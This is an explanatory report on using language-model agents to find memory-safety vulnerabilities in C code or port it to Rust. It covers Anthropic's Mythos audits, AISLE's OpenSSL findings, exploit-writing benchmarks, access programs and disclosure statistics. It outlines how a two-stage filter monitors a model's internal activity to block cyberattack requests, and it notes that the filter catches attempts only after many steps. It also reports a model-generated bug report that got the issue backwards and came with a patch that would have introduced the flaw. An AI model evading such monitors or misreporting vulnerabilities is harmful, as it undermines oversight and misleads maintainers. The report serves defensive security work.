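# Using large language models to find vulnerabilities in C code or port it to memory-safe languages: costs, feasibility and limits

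## Memory errors in C and the two ways to deal with them

C is a programming language from the early 1970s. Programmers have used it to write operating systems, network services and the libraries that other programs use to open images, fonts and video, and much of that code is still in daily use. A C program reads and writes the computer's memory directly, with almost no checks. This makes C fast but allows *memory errors*, which are reads or writes outside the memory that a program may use at that moment. A memory error may only crash the program, or it may let an attacker read the program's data or take control of it. A flaw that an attacker could use in any of these ways is a *vulnerability*, and a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities is an *exploit*.

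People responsible for old C code can use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to deal with memory errors in two ways. They can run an *audit*, in which a model searches the code for vulnerabilities, and then fix the ones it finds. Or they can use a model to *port* the program, which means rewriting it in another language while keeping its behaviour. The new language, usually Rust, should be *memory-safe*, meaning that its compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) or its runtime prevents memory errors in ordinary code.

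### What goes wrong in C

A few lines of C can contain two of the main kinds of memory error.

```c
int scores[4];
scores[4] = 7;                  /* past the end of the array */

int *p = malloc(sizeof(int));   /* ask for room for one number */
free(p);                        /* give it back */
*p = 7;                         /* write to it anyway */
```

The array `scores` has room for four numbers. C counts from zero, so the slots are 0 to 3 and `scores[4]` refers to a fifth slot that does not exist. Writing 7 there overwrites whatever is next in memory, an error called a *buffer overflow*. The lower half of the fragment requests memory, stores its address in the pointer `p`, frees the memory, and then writes to the old address. This is a *use-after-free*, and by then another part of the program may be using that memory.

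C prevents neither mistake. A pointer in C is only an address, with no record of how long the array is or whether the memory is still in use, and an ordinary C compiler adds no code to check. The C standard classes both mistakes as *undefined behaviour*, which means it sets no requirement for what happens next. Brown University's *What Is Ownership?*, part of a teaching edition of the Rust handbook, explains that the program may carry on with nobody noticing, crash at once, or run well until an attacker finds the right input. Freed memory is especially deceptive. According to *MEM30-C. Do not access freed memory*, part of the secure coding standard for C published by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the old contents can stay in place for a while, look valid, and then change unexpectedly.

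Competent programmers don't write code like the fragment above. In real code, the index comes from elsewhere, often a file or a network message, and the programmer has usually thought about it but missed a case. SEI's *ARR30-C. Do not form or use out-of-bounds pointers or array subscripts* gives the example of a function that checks that an index is below the size of the table but not that it is non-negative. It also describes the flaw exploited by the Blaster worm, a Windows loop that copied a computer's name until it reached a backslash, with no adequate limit on how much it copied. The worm caused an estimated $525 million or more in damage.

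Use-after-free errors can be even subtler. SEI's page on freed memory describes one from 2009 in libwmf, a library that reads a Windows image format. The code requested more memory for a list, and the system may meet such a request by moving the list and freeing the original memory. The programmer had handled the case where the request failed, but when it succeeded and the list moved, the code kept writing to the old address.

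### How Rust prevents it

Rust deals with freed memory through *ownership*. The Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the language's official handbook, gives three rules: each value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and Rust frees it when the owner goes out of scope, meaning that the program leaves the block of code in which the owning variable exists. The compiler works out where to free each value and inserts the code to do it, so ordinary Rust code contains no calls to `free`.

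```rust
let a = String::from("hello");
let b = a;          // ownership moves from a to b
println!("{a}");    // the compiler rejects this line
```

If both `a` and `b` still counted as owners, the program would free the same text twice, which is a memory error. So the assignment *moves* the value, and the compiler rejects any later use of `a`. This check happens before the program runs, and according to the handbook, ownership does not slow the program down when it runs.

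Programs would be tedious to write if every function had to take ownership of its data, so Rust also has *borrowing*, which lets a function receive a reference to a value without owning it. According to the Rust Project's *References and Borrowing*, a value may at any moment have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it, and no reference may outlive the value. The mistake in libwmf would break these rules, because lengthening a Rust list requires the one reference that can change it, and the compiler rejects the program if an older reference into the list is used afterwards.

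Ownership does not prevent out-of-bounds accesses such as `scores[4]`, so Rust also uses *bounds checks*. If the compiler can see that an index is too large, it rejects the code. If the index only becomes known while the program runs, the program compares it with the array's length and stops if it is out of range. Google's *Arrays*, a page from the company's Rust course, shows both cases. The compiler removes the comparison wherever it can prove the access safe, so the checks often slow the program only slightly. An attacker may still want to cause the crash, but the program does not expose neighbouring data as a C program might. Brown University's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* makes this comparison with C.

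Inside a block marked `unsafe`, Rust lets a programmer do five things that the compiler otherwise forbids. The two that matter most for old C code are following a *raw pointer*, which is a bare address like a C pointer, and calling a function marked `unsafe`, a group that includes C functions according to the Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do*. The programmer, rather than the compiler, must then guarantee that the code uses memory correctly.

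Rust needs unsafe blocks because its compiler rejects some code that is safe. The Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust* gives the example of a standard function that splits a list into two halves and lets the caller change both. This is safe because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler cannot verify that and rejects the code for having two mutable references to one list. The function therefore uses an unsafe block internally, while its callers can use it from safe code. The `unsafe` keyword does not switch off Rust's other checks, and it helps reviewers because the cause of any memory error should lie in an unsafe block. This helps less when more of the program sits inside such blocks. In a port written almost entirely in unsafe Rust, the cause could be almost anywhere, as in C.

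### How people searched before language models

Human review is the oldest way to audit C code, but reviewers' attention is scarce. SEI notes that memory errors are hard to recognise because a program typically allocates memory and frees it in places that are far apart, and each place looks fine when read alone. Many libraries also have hardly anyone to read them. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a "long tail" of small open-source libraries that a handful of volunteers maintain.

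Static analysis tools examine source code without running it. SEI lists nearly twenty such tools for its rule on array bounds and notes that several cover the rule only partly. It lists two, Astrée and TrustInSoft Analyzer, as able to check the code exhaustively. A tool that never misses an error has to flag everything it cannot prove correct, as Rust's compiler does. This can produce a great many false alarms in old C code, which was not written with such a tool in mind. A tool tuned to raise fewer false alarms misses real errors.

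*Fuzzing*, by contrast, runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash, so fuzzers are usually combined with a *sanitizer*, a tool that stops the program and reports when it commits a memory error. The best known is AddressSanitizer, built at Google and described in *AddressSanitizer* by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012).

AddressSanitizer keeps a map of which memory the program may touch, with one byte of the map describing eight bytes of real memory. Allocations start at multiples of eight, so each group of eight bytes has only nine possible states, in which only the first *k* bytes are usable, with *k* from 0 to 8. The compiler inserts a check before each read and write. For an address *A*, the check reads the map at *A*/8 (rounded down) plus a fixed offset, and stops the program if the access would touch forbidden memory.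 The tool also places strips of forbidden memory around every array, so a write just past the end hits one. When the program frees memory, the tool marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse, which catches most uses through old pointers.

In the 2012 tests, AddressSanitizer slowed programs by 73% on average, and it had already found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium, the browser on which Google bases Chrome. *AddressSanitizer*, the current manual from LLVM, the compiler project that maintains the tool, gives a typical twofold slowdown and advises against using the tool in released software. It also says to expect no false alarms, except from one optional kind of check, so a report from the tool is very good evidence that an error is real.

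The absence of a report is much weaker evidence than a report. Serebryany and colleagues list three kinds of error the tool can miss: a write so far past the end that it clears the forbidden strip and lands in another valid object, a use of freed memory after it has left the quarantine, and a rare misaligned access that straddles the end of an array. Fuzzing itself leaves a larger gap, because a sanitizer reports only errors that occur during a run. If a faulty line runs only with a rare combination of settings, or a file with a correct checksum, a fuzzer may not reach it for years. A memory checker also doesn't detect flaws that involve no misuse of memory, such as giving an unauthorized user access to a file.

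### Agents and tokens

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a request to open a file or run a command, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An agent can read a function, look up the code that calls it, build the program with a sanitizer and try an input. It can also write Rust, read the compiler errors and revise the code.

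Companies that sell access to models charge by the *token*, a unit of text a few characters long. The price per million tokens is usually lower for input than for output, which includes any reasoning the model produces before its answer. Suppose, in round numbers, that a line of C averages ten tokens and input costs $5 per million tokens. A program of half a million lines is then five million tokens, and passing it through the model once costs $25.

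Agents cost more than that sum because each step normally sends the model the whole history so far. If every step adds *k* tokens, then *n* steps send *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. After a hundred steps of 2,000 tokens each, the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the agent has sent the model about ten million. Many providers reduce this cost with a large discount for text that they have recently processed and stored.

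### ImageMagick

Half a million lines is roughly the size of ImageMagick, a free software suite for creating, editing and converting images. Its author, Cristy, recalls in ImageMagick's *History* that it began in 1987 at the chemical company DuPont, where a supervisor wanted to show full-colour pictures on a monitor limited to 256 colours. Cristy released it to the public on August 1, 1990, and it is now in its seventh major version. The project's *Architecture Overview* gives its size as "nearly a half million lines of C code", plus several million more in optional outside libraries for formats such as JPEG, PNG and TIFF.

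ImageMagick handles over 200 formats, from everyday photographs to PDF and film-industry files, and they differ in compression, colour system, bit depth and layout. Each needs code that reads the file byte by byte and should check the values it finds rather than trust them. An image needs memory equal to its width times its height times the number of colour channels times the bytes per channel. With four two-byte channels, that is about 2.3 mebibytes for a picture of 640 by 480 pixels and 4.7 gibibytes for one of 25,000 by 25,000. The width and height come from the file, so whoever made the file chose them. If the code uses one calculation to reserve the memory and another to fill it, it can overflow the buffer.

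That person is often a stranger uploading a picture to a website. Sites that accept profile pictures or photographs of things for sale have to shrink and convert them before displaying them, and ImageMagick does this on a server with a single command. On MagickStudio, its public web interface, the ImageMagick project limits processing time to two minutes and blocks six input types, including SVG and PostScript, as security risks. Memory limits are only partly effective because they do not constrain the outside libraries.

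### Repair the C or replace it

For most of ImageMagick's life, maintainers of C programs could realistically only find and fix memory errors. IFP estimates that converting even a moderately sized C codebase to Rust by hand would typically take scarce, expensive engineers several person-years. In August 2025 it argued that AI had changed this so much that reviewing a translation took more human time than producing one, and it proposed spending $100 million to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030.

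American agencies favour changing the language. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the National Security Agency, calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for these flaws. DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the web page for a US defence research programme to automate the translation of C into Rust, states that "It's not enough to rely on bug-finding tools." The preference is understandable, since IFP cites an estimate that memory errors account for around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. But a general preference for memory-safe languages does not settle whether a particular old program, with users who depend on its existing behaviour, is better rewritten than repaired. IFP concedes that even extensive tests may not show that a translation matches the original.

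Finding and fixing memory errors in ImageMagick means searching half a million lines of C for errors that decades of review and fuzzing may have missed, and C would still allow new ones. Porting it means rewriting those lines in Rust so that they handle more than 200 formats as the old code did, then deciding what to do about the several million lines of code in the libraries it depends on.

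## How a language model searches a codebase for vulnerabilities

Language models first helped find vulnerabilities by assisting fuzzers. A fuzzer cannot test a library by itself, because a library's functions do nothing until another program calls them. Somebody has to write a *harness*, a small program that passes the fuzzer's generated data to one of those functions. If no harness reaches a piece of code, the fuzzer never tests it.

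Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years, mostly with harnesses written by people. In August 2023 its team began using a language model to write harnesses. Google (2024) splits the work into five steps: draft a harness, fix it until it compiles, run it and repair obvious mistakes, run it for longer and work out what caused each crash, and fix the vulnerability. At first the model could do only the first two. By November 2024 it could do the first four, and its harnesses had reached more than 370,000 lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects that existing harnesses had not reached.

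The new harnesses exposed 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities in projects that had already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. Another was in cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data, in a function that a human-written harness already tested. Google explains that running a line of code does not show that it is safe, since it may misbehave only under certain settings or in certain program states. A new harness can run the same line under different conditions.

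In this arrangement the model chooses which code to fuzz, but the fuzzer still tests it, and no one needs to suspect a bug before the code crashes.

### An agent for every file

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a search that starts from suspicion instead. They used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release to the public.

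In one method, researchers put the program and its source code in a container, an environment with no connection to the internet or other systems. Inside it, they start an agent with a short, general instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it, sometimes adding diagnostic code or using a debugger. If the hypothesis fails, the agent forms another. It finishes by either reporting that it found nothing or writing a bug report with a demonstration and steps to reproduce the bug.

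Agents given the same instruction and the same code would tend to find the same bug repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues therefore give each agent a different file to concentrate on, which also lets them run many agents at once. To avoid spending money on files that are very unlikely to contain a vulnerability, they first have the model rank every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines some constants gets a 1, while a file that interprets raw data from the internet or checks users' passwords gets a 5. The agents start with the highest-ranked files and work down the list. In ImageMagick, the code that decodes uploaded pictures would presumably rank near the top. The ranking is only a rough first estimate, so a bug in a file that the model wrongly ranks low will be found late, or missed if the money runs out first.

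When the agents have finished, another agent reads their reports and judges whether each bug is real and whether it matters. This step is meant to filter out reports that are technically correct but describe minor problems in obscure situations. Sanitizers and human reviewers then check the findings before they are sent to a maintainer.

The setup is very simple. The instructions don't list bug types to look for, and according to Carlini and colleagues, almost all the vulnerabilities came from runs in which no person intervened after the start. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work. The team attributes the model's ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

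The team looked for new bugs rather than testing the model on old ones because the training data could not have described a bug that nobody had reported. A model that finds a published vulnerability may just be recalling it from training. When the team gave Mythos Preview some known flaws in the Linux kernel, the model in a few cases referred to published accounts of how to exploit them.

### Two old bugs

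The oldest bug the team described was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The bug involved TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to make sure all the data arrives. When some data goes missing, the receiving computer can report which stretches it already has, so that the sender resends only what is missing. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998. Its kernel keeps a list of the gaps in the data and updates it whenever the receiver sends one of these reports.

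The code checked that each reported stretch ended within the valid range, but it did not check where the stretch began. On its own, this did no harm. Elsewhere, the code could remove the last gap from the list and then try to attach a new one to it, which meant writing to an address that no longer existed. This could happen only if the same number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which should have been impossible. But TCP's sequence numbers wrap around to zero when they reach their maximum, and OpenBSD's method of comparing them gave wrong answers when two numbers were very far apart. Real connections never produce such numbers, but the missing check let an attacker supply them and crash any OpenBSD machine that answered a TCP connection.

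Each of these pieces of code is reasonable on its own, and the vulnerability arises only when they are combined. A fuzzer would have had to find that combination by trying inputs, with little sign that it was getting close. An agent that reads the code can identify a condition that seems impossible and look for a way to trigger it.

The second bug was in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to encode and decode video. In H.264, a common video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Before it starts, it fills the table with a value that means "no slice yet", but that value is also a possible slice number. Ordinary video uses only a handful of slices per frame, far below that number. If a frame has enough slices to reach it, the decoder can treat an empty entry as a real neighbour and write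 outside its memory.

The confusion of the two meanings dates from 2003, and a 2010 reorganization of the code turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The tests reached the line but never in the state that made it dangerous, which is the limitation Google had described. Somebody reading the code can see that one value has two meanings without having to make a video that triggers the bug.

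The OpenBSD bug let an attacker crash machines but not take them over, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg bug would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The maintainers of both projects have fixed the bugs. The team chose these two cases itself, so they don't show how often a run fails. It ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, which also produced several dozen other findings, and several hundred times on FFmpeg.

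### Seven thousand entry points

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. Together these have roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a harness feeds data into a project. The model gets one run at each entry point. Anthropic then grades the worst crash the model causes on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over which instructions the program executes.

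Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model at the time, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, reached tier 2 about 100 times, and caused one crash at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten programs that had the latest fixes installed.

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes, and the number of severe ones rose from almost none to more than ten. More than nine in ten of its runs found nothing. The test cannot show whether each of those entry points had no bug or had one that a second run might have caught.

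Anthropic has since changed the test. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, uses about 830 entry points from 228 projects, all with known inputs that cause a crash. Mythos Preview caused a crash at 76.7% of these. The same model had managed less than 10% in April, so most of the difference must come from the choice of entry points. The newer percentages are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the chance of finding a bug in arbitrary software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, adds results for two later models.

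| Model | Published | Runs with at least a crash | Runs with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | before June 2026 | 61.5% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 76.7% | 12 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 78.7% | 17 |

Apart from Opus 4.8, the models are within four percentage points of each other at causing a crash, but the number of programs they took over ranges from 4 to 17. Opus 5 found about as much as Mythos 5, which Anthropic, unlike with Opus 5, does not sell to everybody. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it described the model as better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

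The scores may have clustered around 80% only because the remaining entry points are unusually hard or faulty, so they don't necessarily mean that progress in finding bugs has stopped. Newer models have also come out since. In an early version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page from October, Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet.

### Finding a bug and exploiting it

A test on Firefox shows the difference between finding bugs and exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then asked its models to turn those crashes into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

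Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the test consisted of 250 trials, five for each of 50 vulnerabilities, and that every trial started from a known crash. The test therefore does not measure how well a model searches for vulnerabilities. The task was also easier than a real attack because Carlini and colleagues ran the engine without the browser's sandbox and other outer defences. On the same 250 trials, Anthropic reports 131 exploits for Opus 5, 221 for Mythos 5 and 245 for Mythos 5.1. The success rate on this test rose from under 1% to 98% in less than a year.

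Maintainers of C libraries mostly need models to find vulnerabilities rather than exploit them. They can fix a buffer overflow without knowing how an attacker would use it, although a working exploit helps show that the bug is real and serious. For them, the relevant comparison is how well Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities relative to models that were already publicly available.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and placed the model some seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was much less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organizations rose sharply when the model came out, to 142% above the 2025 level in April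 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of model use at the time, and a sharp increase in searching would have produced more findings even with an older model. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but noted that it had not found any new kinds of vulnerability.

The best reason for doubt came from curl, a data-transfer program built into many other products. After its maintainers had checked the code with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have. That may be right, but curl still had other vulnerabilities. About two weeks after Epoch AI's analysis, AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing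 vulnerabilities, announced six new ones in curl, including the oldest ever reported in the project.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

AISLE has had its most striking results with OpenSSL, whose C code researchers have picked over for decades because so much depends on it. The company started its search in August 2025. OpenSSL's security release of September 2025 fixed four vulnerabilities, three of which came from AISLE. The release of January 27, 2026 fixed twelve, and AISLE had reported all of them. In a post that Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reproduced with approval, the company counted 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 catalogue numbers as its own. (The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities gives each entry a number that starts with "CVE" and a year.)

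Of the twelve vulnerabilities in January, OpenSSL rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The high-severity one was a buffer overflow that could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker run code remotely. Some of the faulty code dated back to 1998. Several of the twelve were crashes or memory errors, which a fuzzer can in principle find. Among the others, one made a digital signature function silently cut off part of the data, and another was a weakness in an encryption mode that appeared only on certain hardware. Flaws like these may not cause a crash, and finding them requires some idea of what the code is supposed to do.

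AISLE builds more around the model than Anthropic does. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* describes a system that uses several models and finds, checks and patches vulnerabilities in one loop. (A "zero-day" here is a vulnerability that the software's developers did not know about.) After OpenSSL's April 2026 release, AISLE's total was twenty zero-days, and OpenSSL had adopted its patches for ten of them. The system also examines proposed changes to OpenSSL before the maintainers accept them, and in 2025 it caught several vulnerabilities at that stage.

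AISLE reported one of the April vulnerabilities on January 6, and a researcher at Anthropic reported it independently 63 days later. Fort, who helped find it for AISLE, takes this as support for his view that the system around the models matters more than the models. He admits that one case cannot prove much. The evidence is also weak because AISLE had been working on OpenSSL for months, and nobody knows how much effort Anthropic had put in. Fort also has a commercial interest in this view, since he has a system to sell. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same code and the same budget.

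It is also hard to tell from outside how much of the work people did. AISLE attributes the discoveries to its autonomous analyzer, while OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, names human finders, as such lists do. It credits January's moderate-severity flaw to two AISLE researchers and one person from another firm, and the fix came from an OpenSSL developer. The list does confirm that the vulnerabilities were real and that AISLE reported them. Many announcements in this field lack such confirmation.

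### Who may run such an audit

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on sale, because the abilities that let a model find and fix vulnerabilities also let it exploit them. Instead, in April 2026 it set up Project Glasswing, which gave organizations that defend important software access to the model. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

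For everyone else, Anthropic has relied on filters. In June it released a single model under two names, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has a two-stage filter, which Anthropic describes in outline. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything that seems related to cyberattacks. Each flagged request then goes to a separate language model, which blocks it or lets it through. In most products, a blocked request goes to the older and weaker Opus 4.8 instead. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the filter caught 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 steps on average.

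The early filters also hindered defenders. Anthropic began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 in July, and did the same with Fable 5.1 in September, but it continued to block searches of compiled programs. Anthropic argues that defenders usually have their software's source code, while people who search compiled programs are more often attackers who lack it. It admits that the filter on Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work.

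A volunteer who maintains a C library can thus run much of the April workflow with a model that anyone can buy. The likely trouble comes when an agent has found something and tries to demonstrate it, because Anthropic's filters may interrupt attempts to validate an exploit. Since October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access with looser filters:

- *Defense Access* is open to individuals, including open-source maintainers, on any paid plan. They have to prove their identity with an official document and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
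- *Red Team Access* is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. It allows up to 75 users and requires evidence such as professional certifications or credit for earlier discoveries.
- *Specialized Access* is for tests of critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing move to this level.

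By default, an approved organization may use this access only on its own code and systems, so a security firm that wants to audit a client's software needs a second approval. Anthropic may refuse applicants because of the country they operate in or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it can withdraw access at its discretion. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme. AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

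Some organizations can get the results without using the model directly. Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a codebase and suggest patches for a person to review. Few volunteer projects are enterprise customers, but Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund that gives model credits to organizations that help open-source maintainers.

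These rules probably limit exploits more than searches. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level to Mythos in June, and people can run such models on their own computers without any company's filter. Distinguishing source code from compiled programs does not help much either. It may separate the owner of a commercial product from an attacker, but attackers can download the source code of ImageMagick, OpenSSL and FFmpeg as easily as maintainers can.

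## Confirming the reports and getting the bugs fixed

Before an agent's bug report can protect users, someone has to check whether the bug is real, new and serious (*triage*), a maintainer has to write and release a fix, and users have to install it. Models have sped up the search for bugs much more than these later steps. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

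### Crashes as evidence

Memory errors are the easiest vulnerabilities to confirm. Somebody runs the agent's input on a copy of the program built with a sanitizer and checks whether the sanitizer reports an error. They don't have to trust the model or follow its explanation. Carlini and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for concentrating on memory errors.

The clearest example is a two-week search of Firefox, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). After twenty minutes, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free in the browser's JavaScript engine. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it before sending it to Mozilla, and by then the model had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without checking each case by hand. The search eventually covered nearly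 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports, all of which described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues.

Only 22 of the 112 reports led to entries in the CVE catalogue. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, and that the other 90 or so reports concerned ordinary crashes and logic errors. A sanitizer can show that a program misused its memory, but not that an attacker could exploit the error, so Mozilla's engineers had to judge that themselves. They told Ben Asher and colleagues that minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed fixes helped them trust the reports.

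Logic flaws are harder to confirm. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A program that accepts a forged certificate keeps running normally, so a sanitizer reports nothing. Recognizing the error requires knowing which certificates the library should reject.

A model can get this kind of judgement backwards. In November 2026 curl's maintainers received a report claiming that some of their code was unsafe. The code was correct, and the patch submitted with the report would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, describes the case in a series of posts (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

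A pipeline can still require a demonstration when no sanitizer applies. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026), a post to the oss-security mailing list, describes an agent-assisted audit of Rust packages and some larger programs that use them. Most memory errors cannot occur in ordinary Rust, so many of the findings were of other kinds, such as inputs that make a program stop or run extremely slowly. The pipeline discarded or downgraded any candidate that did not reproduce on the real software. By August 6, Sergei G had confirmed 63 findings by reproducing them and sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. In Sergei G's experience, findings that rest only on reading the code are where most AI-assisted security work "turns into noise".

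### How serious the bugs are

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic could describe very few of them, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the findings and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. The main evidence was a sample of 198 reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, if this rate of agreement held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

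In *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had extrapolated "thousands" from those 198 reviews, and that nobody outside the company could tell how many of the bugs were exploitable. The way the reports were selected is a bigger problem than their number. Anthropic's policy was to send the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the sample was probably not random. A random sample of 198 would be enough to put the true rate of agreement within about four percentage points of 89%.

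In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that agreement about severity does not show how often the model's unfiltered output flags code that is fine. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible vulnerabilities in already corrected code.

Severity also depends on where the software runs. In April Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of Linux, assessed five possible vulnerabilities that an Anthropic researcher found in the Linux kernel with an earlier Claude model. It rated two as moderate and two as low, and judged the fifth to be a stability bug with no security consequences. One of the low-rated bugs was in a file-sharing service that Red Hat's default setup does not expose outside the internal network. Red Hat has an interest in presenting its product as safe, and five bugs are a small sample,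 but the reasoning is sound. A company that exposes the same service outside its internal network would have to rate the bug higher.

In May, Anthropic published results from a larger sample of 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had assessed these reports and found that 90.6% described real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% described ones that were high or critical. The reviewers therefore agreed with the model's exact severity rating on at most 62% of the reports, compared with 89% in April. If these rates held for all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical in open-source code, nearly 3,900 would deserve that rating. The larger sample, with almost nine times as many reviews, therefore still supported the estimate of "thousands", but the model's severity ratings were much less reliable than they had appeared in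 the first sample.

According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities by November 2 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The claim of thousands of bugs therefore no longer depends on extrapolation, at least when all severities are counted. But the definition of "confirmed" is generous. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code.

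Maintainers can reach a very different figure from similar reports. In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects, and on November 5 it received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining one was the report that had the issue backwards.

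Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the rate Anthropic's reviewers find, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains part of the gap between the two figures. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

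### Five thousand reports, 629 patches

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's totals for May 22, which makes it possible to compare them with November's.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
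| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

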